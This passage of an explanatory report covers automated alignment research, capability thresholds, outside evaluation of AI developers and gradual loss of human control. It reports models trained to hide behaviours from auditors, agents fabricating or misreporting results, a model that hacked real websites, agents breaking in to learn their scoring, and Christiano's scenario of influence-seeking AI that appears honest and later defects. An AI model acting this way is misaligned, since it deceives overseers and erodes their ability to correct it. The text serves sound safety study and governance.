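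Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The two models are also only two points apart on Epoch's index, less than half of what a doubling of software efficiency adds. The result is encouraging if capabilities grow in a series of small steps, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would work across a large one.

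#### Finding hidden faults

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could find faults that a model conceals. The researchers gave 56 models hidden behaviors and trained them not to confess. The investigator's success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confession made models harder to expose. Auditors of a real model don't know whether it has a fault or how the fault got there, so they would have trouble interpreting an audit that finds nothing.

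AI does better at catching errors when it can compare a claim with a record. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed two long projects and found five cases in which an agent had invented or misreported results. The agent coordinating the work, which had been told to double-check everything, caught all five.

#### Choosing questions

In a test by Baig and colleagues, the best model did only slightly better than guessing when it chose between safety proposals. However, it was scored on whether it matched researchers' choices, and the researchers often disagreed. They agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and even their confident judgments after discussion matched only 68% of the time.

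*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* describes a different test. Its author hid the follow-up experiments in four safety papers and asked seven models to propose them. Together the models recovered all eight experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, and the newer Claude Fable 5 did no better than Sonnet 4.6. A commenter doubted the results, partly because four papers is a very small sample. The test also gave models no credit for good experiments missing from the original paper.

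Good judgment about which ideas to try may matter less when experiments are easy to run and a score shows which ones worked. In the ten-fault study, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But someone still had to choose the ten faults and build the tests.

#### Judging what a result means

AI agents often misread their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with the logged results. In one task, the score differed more between two runs of the same setup than it did after most deliberate changes, yet the agents kept reporting improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

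Such mistakes can be hard to see in the finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines 117 papers written by agents. Many looked competitive to reviewers who saw only the text, but none met the standard of a leading conference once reviewers also checked the code and data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

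The agents appeared more honest in the two long projects. The reviewers found no attempt to hide or distort data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents were less careful about the conference's rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

### Toner's case for starting now

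Toner argues that if AI progress is jagged and some abilities can lag for years, people who want AI to be good at safety research, biodefense or cyberdefense should push those uses as hard as they can now, so that these don't end up among the things AI does badly. If AI improved evenly, safety researchers could reasonably wait, because a better model would soon do everything better, including alignment research and defense, and work on today's models would be partly wasted.

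This assumes that effort can change which abilities come first. There is good reason to think it can, because AI tends to be better at tasks that developers have worked to improve it on. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few worked examples to train on, so it could easily be neglected. Forethought argues that some tools, such as AI that helps people make decisions together, need to be in wide use before an explosion begins. But Carlsmith warns that people may spend a great deal of time getting a model to give help that the next one would give easily, and that some of what they learn may make AI more capable in general.

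Software security is the best test of Toner's argument, because AI became good at it early and defenders started using it immediately. In 2026, confirmed fixes have lagged far behind the flaws found. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. In November, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix, though some of the rest may have been reported recently or fixed without anyone having recorded it yet.

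Microsoft did far better with its own products. It fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft controls its code and pays people to repair it. An outside maintainer who receives a report has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers to do this work.

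The comparison supports Toner's advice to start early, since defenders have repaired thousands of weaknesses that attackers could otherwise have found with similar tools. It also suggests that a model better at finding flaws would now add little in many places. The bottleneck formula implies that funding maintainers and building AI that can write and test repairs would help more. Until maintainers repair the reported flaws, each new report adds to a list that would be very valuable to an attacker.

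### Where people fit in

If AI stays uneven, people can cover its weak spots for longer. Toner expects teams of people and AI, which she calls "centaurs", to remain important for quite a long time, and wants more research on how to design them. For alignment research, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods that score well, and people then refine the most promising ones.

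This suits the agents' current strengths and is cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in their study and a human researcher $150. But it leaves people with far too much to read. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and at half an hour each, reviewing them all would take one person about 20 working weeks and cost $120,000. The team therefore had each agent write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results. Reviewers could then read just the leading entries, and the agents couldn't invent a justification after seeing the results. AI systems can also monitor one another, which saves people time but is only as reliable as the monitors.

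People working with AI can make up for its weak spots only if they can recognize them and have time to act. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand question did worse than those who worked without it, and the software company whose developers doubled their output soon let AI do most of its code review.

### When people can no longer judge the work

Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research could fail disastrously even if no AI is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A company could end up with a large body of convincing research and wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. That would be worse than finding no solution, because the company would release the model with confidence.

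They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent gives a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

Even sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 170,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI behaves, and that this would make them all miss the danger. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%, and a thousand more studies based on that theory wouldn't bring it below 10%. Copies of one model are especially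 likely to produce research with this flaw because they share the same training and ways of reasoning.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he would automate the work in stages. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have judged fairly well for centuries. AI could do a huge amount of it first, including experiments on how to check the arguments that are harder to test. People could check those arguments by dividing a difficult judgment into smaller ones, or by having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. They could also study how an AI reaches its conclusions, as they do when deciding whether to trust a colleague. At first, the AI would only have to match top human experts, whose work other experts can already evaluate to some extent.

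Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods are ready. The smaller questions may still require judgment, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share the same errors. Developers could instead train an AI on tasks people can check and hope that its judgment carries over to tasks they can't. That approach is no easier to verify, because nobody can measure the AI's success on the second group of tasks.

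The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the work will be of this kind. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that ordinary experiments will be nearly enough to produce a trustworthy AI researcher, though he expects the full path to superintelligence to need more conceptual work. So far, people can follow what the agents do. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' ideas than they would have spent inventing them. They expect the work to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to produce work that people can understand.

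Researchers can test how well people would cope before that point. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and measuring whether AI help leads them to the experts' answers. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that people can check its answers against results it wasn't trained on. If non-experts with AI help are often confidently wrong on such questions, experts supervising a stronger AI should expect the same problem.

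## Where should safety thresholds be set for an uneven system?

If people may lose the ability to judge an AI's work, developers have to set capability thresholds beforehand. These are levels of ability at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding protections or holding the model back. The most familiar candidate, "human-level AI", is hard to apply to an uneven system because its abilities reach human level at different times. An average benchmark score would cross a threshold on a single date, but it can stay low after one ability has become dangerous.

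### Two systems with the same average

Suppose testers score two systems on hacking, biology, AI research, persuasion and office work. On their scale, 50 is the level of a typical professional and 90 is the level of one of the best in the world. One system scores 50 in every domain. The other scores 98 in hacking and 38 in each of the other four, so it also averages 50.

| Rule | Even system | Hacking specialist |
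|---|---|---|
| Act if the average reaches 60 | no action | no action |
| Act if the average reaches 50 | action | action |
| Act if every score reaches 50 | action | no action |
| Act if any score reaches 90 | no action | action |

The third rule, which takes "human-level AI" literally, misses the more dangerous system. Lowering the threshold for the average score catches the specialist, but it also forces the developer to restrict a system that does nothing better than an ordinary professional. The average also becomes less sensitive to a jump in one domain as testers add more domains. When a system's hacking score rises from 38 to 98, its average over five domains rises by 12 points, but its average over twenty domains rises by only 3, which looks like ordinary progress.

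The specialist's weaknesses offer little protection, because a criminal can choose the target and handle the money without help from AI. But the fourth rule also has a gap, because the even system triggers no alarm in any single domain, yet might be able to carry out a plan that needs moderate skill at five things. Developers who set thresholds by domain therefore also need to test systems on whole tasks that combine several skills.

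### How developers' frameworks work

The leading developers already set thresholds by domain. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, and such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

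OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates each model separately for hacking, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement. "High" is a serious rating and "Critical" is the highest. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in the first two areas but below High in self-improvement, and chose safeguards to match. A single overall rating would have been too strict in one area or too lax in the others.

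A High rating has meant adding safeguards before release. A Critical rating for hacking means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). When GPT-6 Astra became the first model to get that rating, OpenAI delayed its release and tightened internal controls on it.

Developers have to choose which domains to cover, and they choose differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves hacking out of its core threat models, which cover misaligned AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. He understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with it anyway.

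Developers also can't keep a model below a threshold just by not training it for the skill in question. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. When an overall index rises, developers therefore have good reason to rerun the full set of domain tests, even though the rise is a poor reason to restrict the model.

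### Hacking came first

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI then introduced a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberately planted way in.

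AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

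AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models, or how the models would perform against an alert security team. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and both Astra models at Critical, and the results do support those ratings.

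GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the hacking specialist in the example. It broke into a hardened network every time but fell short of Epoch's employee standard on every office task. A government that planned to act only once AI could replace an ordinary office worker would not yet have acted.

The success rate also went from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. The underlying skill may have grown quite smoothly, but a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how close a failing model came. To get earlier warning, testers need to record how far each failed attempt gets, or use a series of networks, each only slightly harder than the last.

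### The threshold for research acceleration

Testers can at least try out a model's hacking on a network. No single task shows how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is the ability most likely to bring on an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets a threshold for it anyway. As Cotra summarizes the rule, two conditions have to hold:

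1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This definition has changed several times. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April after readers found the February version unclear, and said the substance stayed about the same. The company's August risk report lists another update.

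#### What METR found in the first risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that assess, threat by threat, how dangerous its models are. The February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

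Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low.

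Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure is biased, because a company that rechecks only the alarming answers corrects mistakes that overstate the risk but leaves those that understate it.

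METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had tested for the wrong thing. Progress could speed up enormously without research being fully automated, for example if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. METR still accepted the low risk estimate because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without anyone reporting that it had automated a field of research.

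#### How close Anthropic is to the line

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 15. The public version described a significant speedup from AI, but less than twofold. METR also had access to the private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

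METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the full threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic's pace, thinks the company has already met it.

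Whether Cotra is right depends partly on the baseline. Anthropic's rule uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was rather slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 1.2 times METR's baseline, METR's doubling is only a 1.67-fold increase under the rule. The second condition depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which METR and Tadepalli still dispute. The word "plausibly" makes this condition fairly easy to meet, which is appropriate for a rule meant to give warning.

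### The trouble with a line on a smooth curve

If the threshold is research at twice its old speed, a company at 1.97 times that speed faces almost the same dangers as one at 2.03, and the two differ by about a week and a half of progress in a year. If capabilities grew in large jumps, a developer could set the threshold between two levels, and everybody would agree on which side a model fell. Gradual growth leaves no such gap, but a threshold is still useful because, like a speed limit, it gives people a definite number to prepare for and lets them notice when someone ignores it.

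The speedup is measured much less precisely than the threshold is defined. METR's main estimate of the speedup was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The table assumes errors of that size and shows how often a developer would act if it required an estimate of at least 2, and how often if it required only 1.5.

| True speedup | Acts at an estimate of 2 | Acts at an estimate of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
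| 1.3 | less than 1% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 92% | over 99% |

A developer that waits until its estimate shows a doubling will miss a true doubling half the time. These figures are optimistic because METR's interval covers only part of the uncertainty.

Better models are also harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At one doubling every four months,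 that interval spans almost eleven months of progress. By November, METR had the same trouble with the abilities most relevant to AI research, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as harder and harder to measure.

This leaves much to judgment, usually that of the developer, who has a stake in the result because crossing a threshold can mean a late release, expensive safeguards or lost customers. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He thinks companies should honor thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to ignore them.

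OpenAI and Anthropic have recently behaved better than one would expect from this argument. OpenAI gave its own model the highest possible risk rating for hacking and delayed its release. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold, though a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have made good decisions so far about what to release and when, and expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of the official threshold. Relying on this means trusting the companies' judgment, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

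### Leaving a margin

Developers can allow for both growth and error by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left such a margin by letting Anthropic release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to put the stronger protections in place before release.

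The policy's wording doesn't say how far is far enough, but one can work out a minimum. A model may improve for the whole time between one test and the next, and its successors will keep improving while the company builds the protections. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs six months to build them. Capability then has nine months to grow. The trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of:

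2^(9 / doubling time in months)

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's time horizon in hacking doubled every eight months. In February it revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The company should act when a model's horizon reaches 46% of the dangerous length under the older estimate, but at 27% under the newer one. A margin set in November would therefore have been far too narrow three months later, and the next models improved faster than even the February estimate implied. The margin would need to be wider still to allow for measurement error.

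Wide margins have drawbacks. The table of errors shows that if the true speedup is only 1.3, a developer who acts at an estimated speedup of 1.5 will still act nearly one time in five. Restrictions on hacking also hinder people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had trouble with models refusing their requests, so OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

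With graded responses, false alarms would be frequent but cause little disruption. At the outer edge of the margin, a developer might only have to test more often and tell the government. Stronger security could come next, with a halt to release or training only near the dangerous level. The approach works only if the developer maintains the protections it adds. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

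### Who should measure, and what

Outside testers don't lose sales when a model crosses a safety threshold, and they can notice things that a company overlooks in good faith. Mowshowitz mentions a test at Anthropic in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a review it ran after the trouble at OpenAI.

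AISI's work on Zero Energy shows how much an outside reviewer can do with good access. AISI designed its own test with the help of the security firm SpecterOps, switched the safeguards off, and examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. METR has had less freedom, and Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report. Anthropic had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report and was based only on that report. Anthropic did not use its veto in either case. METR had far more access for its assessment of Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Outside review of this kind replaces trust in the developer with trust in the reviewer, which is an improvement as long as the reviewer is free to say that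 the developer is wrong.

The measured speed of progress is also a late signal, since it takes months of new models to establish. METR has recommended following earlier signs, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on the various inputs to research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a longer list. It includes:

- how researchers divide their time
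- how much of a company's computing goes to which kind of work
- what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips rather than to staff
- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge of them

Several of these measure what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people who understand it. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, the gap would have shown up as a falling share of code changes that a person reviewed.

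No single indicator would be enough. A company might give AI more high-stakes decisions because AI had become more reliable, but this would be a reason for concern if defects in AI-written work were also rising. Companies could also learn to make any one number look good once a threshold depended on it, which is harder to do with several at once.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They consider how a company divides its compute one of the easier figures for it to track. That figure is missing from the dispute over Anthropic's threshold. If Anthropic reported each quarter how much compute it used for experiments, outsiders could check whether Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains much of the acceleration, and therefore whether the rule's second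 condition holds.

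## Could people lose control gradually, without any sudden event?

Developers use capability thresholds to judge when a single model has become dangerous. But people could also lose control to thousands of models that each stay below every threshold, if companies, governments and individuals keep handing decisions to them. This danger arises mainly if AI capabilities grow gradually, because AI takes years to spread through a society's institutions.

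### Christiano's two stories

Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual, but he never considered a gradual takeoff safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he told two stories of failure in place of the usual one, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He thought his stories were closer to what failure would look like.

In one scenario, AI becomes extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. An AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because that result can't be scored. This gap between verifiable tasks and other tasks would extend across society. Companies would use AI to raise profits, and police forces would use it to reduce reported crime. At first that would mostly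 help people, but sooner or later the easiest way to reduce reported crime may be to discourage reports. People could correct such measures until the system became too complex for them to correct without AI, which would again be pursuing something measurable. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

The other story concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and an influence-seeking AI has reason to score well because that is how it gets used and trusted. If developers favor systems that seem honest, they may only reward skill at seeming honest. Such systems would be helpful for years. Their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures in which the AI systems stopped cooperating with people.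 The chance to prevent this sudden failure, called "going out with a bang", would have passed quietly long before it began.

Christiano also imagines a version with no catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. A commenter objected that the post's mild wording misleads readers, because AI systems in this position would control the world's armies and could take what they wanted by force.

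Christiano did not know how often training would produce AI that seeks influence. Developers change models in small steps, so they might notice an AI seeking influence while its attempts are still too crude to succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the scenario about measurement better than the one about influence, since they broke in mainly to find out how a program would score them.

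### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, and it shrinks each time AI replaces a person.

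People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labor. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can afford it, and most people can afford it because they work. If AI does the work, people no longer earn the wages that give them influence over what the economy produces. Companies that require close human supervision of AI may lose out to companies that don't. Workers and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI is about to replace, which speeds up the change.

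The early stages of a gradual loss of control could look like good news. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks. The rise fits the weak-link account, in which human work is well paid as long as it is the bottleneck.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people start with all the income, and their income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy, increasingly run by and for AI, grows by 20%. After 20 years they are 80% richer but receive less than 5% of total income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies could outbid them for land and energy.

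Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it persisted partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

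Governments need people for money and for force. A state that depends on taxing its citizens has reason to educate them and give them some say, while states that depend on oil revenue can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed mainly AI companies might come to resemble an oil state. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it formed.

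### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may fail to keep one another in check, because influence can flow between them for bad purposes as well as good ones. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies that profit from replacing workers will likewise have reason to lobby against limits on doing so, and will have more money for lobbying as more workers are replaced.

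Fixing one system can also strain another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state makes it more important to protect them from manipulation.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

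*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument unconvincing. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies, land and chips, and receive the income from them. Competition doesn't require AI to own anything, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. To avoid lasting dependence on the state, the paper suggests that governments could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns.

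The critic expects people to shape culture through what they choose to consume, as long as they have the money. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading AI countries. The critic's central point is that if AI is aligned, these people can ask it whether they are about to lose control and get a truthful answer. They also have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent that. The critic therefore considers everyone losing control despite aligned AI about ten times less likely than a small group taking nearly all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

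Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so the critic's argument again depends entirely on the state. The critic answered that people's income already depends on the state in this way. Kulveit also argued that culture forms consumers' tastes, so people don't simply bring fixed tastes to a market. People with almost no money can influence billionaires through anonymous social media accounts.

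Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge will keep real control. Government AI will probably serve the institution, which may not serve its head. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has hardly any say over them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. The objection seems historically right, and it makes the monarchy a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

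The critique is persuasive against the claim that everyone will lose control, but much less persuasive against the claim that people who own little will. Someone who lives on wages would lose most of their influence whether it went to AI systems or to a few hundred owners. The critic accepts that such a concentration of power is a serious risk and that it could happen without anyone trying to seize power.

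Another weak point is how truthful AI will be. To make the best case for the other side, the critic imagined companies selling AI that flatters users because customers prefer it, and governments wanting AI that justifies their policies. Nobody would then get a clear warning, even though developers would know how to build AI that gives one. The critic found this version more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

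### Why there may be no alarm

The critic also thinks people can leave much of this work for later, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and respond with the help of more capable AI. But they have to notice the problem first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. A government can investigate a break-in or shut down a dangerous model, but with a gradual loss of control it would have no culprit to pursue and no obvious date on which to act.

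Each handover can be sensible by itself. The software company let AI take over much of its code review because people could not keep up. A benefits office might hand over routine applications, then appeals, and then the drafting of the rules. If errors fell each time, a manager would find it hard to justify refusing the next handover.

Suppose that each year institutions hand AI 10% of the decisions people still make. People would make fewer than half of all decisions after seven years and fewer than 10% after 22. Their share would fall by 10 percentage points in the first year but by only about one in the 22nd, so anyone watching for sudden changes would be less alarmed as the process neared its end. By then it would also be harder to reverse, because few people would remember how to do the work.

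Christiano doubts that there will be any "discrete point" at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and the harm would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. He also points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly by measuring what share of economic output goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and how complex laws are becoming. A government could set limits on these figures in advance, much as developers do for capabilities. Interpreting them would be harder, since an AI that carries out a person's wishes well may increase that person's influence.

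Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but hardly consider people organizing to stop it. New technologies have usually provoked such reactions, and local opposition to American data centers may be an early sign of one. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social break before the AI arrives. Resistance therefore makes a gradual loss of control less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people stay in control. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most will be poorly aimed and that countries that do slow down will fall behind.

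### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, looks at individuals. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one common pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

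The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, which was rated severe in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it.

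Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so this is a small, measured case of Christiano's worry about pursuing approval instead of people's real interests. The share of these conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes only from conversations users chose to rate, so it may reflect a change in who gave feedback.

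None of this measures whether people are losing influence over institutions, but Sharma and colleagues, who include two of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers, suggest a possible connection. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win but their work reflects the people's values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from those values before AI has replaced anyone.

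Evidence from workplaces is thinner. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes MIT research at more than 20 companies, where staff were shifting toward supervising work. A job title doesn't show whether a supervisor has more influence than before or just approves what the AI proposes.

### Can a small lead become a decisive one?

Competition drives many of these handovers, because a company or country that keeps people in charge risks losing to one that doesn't. A developer far ahead of its rivals would feel less of this pressure, but it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Many people expect gradual growth to prevent such an advantage by keeping several developers at similar levels of capability.

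Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world even if AI progress were gradual, resembling the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Since industrialization began, a country 30 years ahead of all others could probably have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

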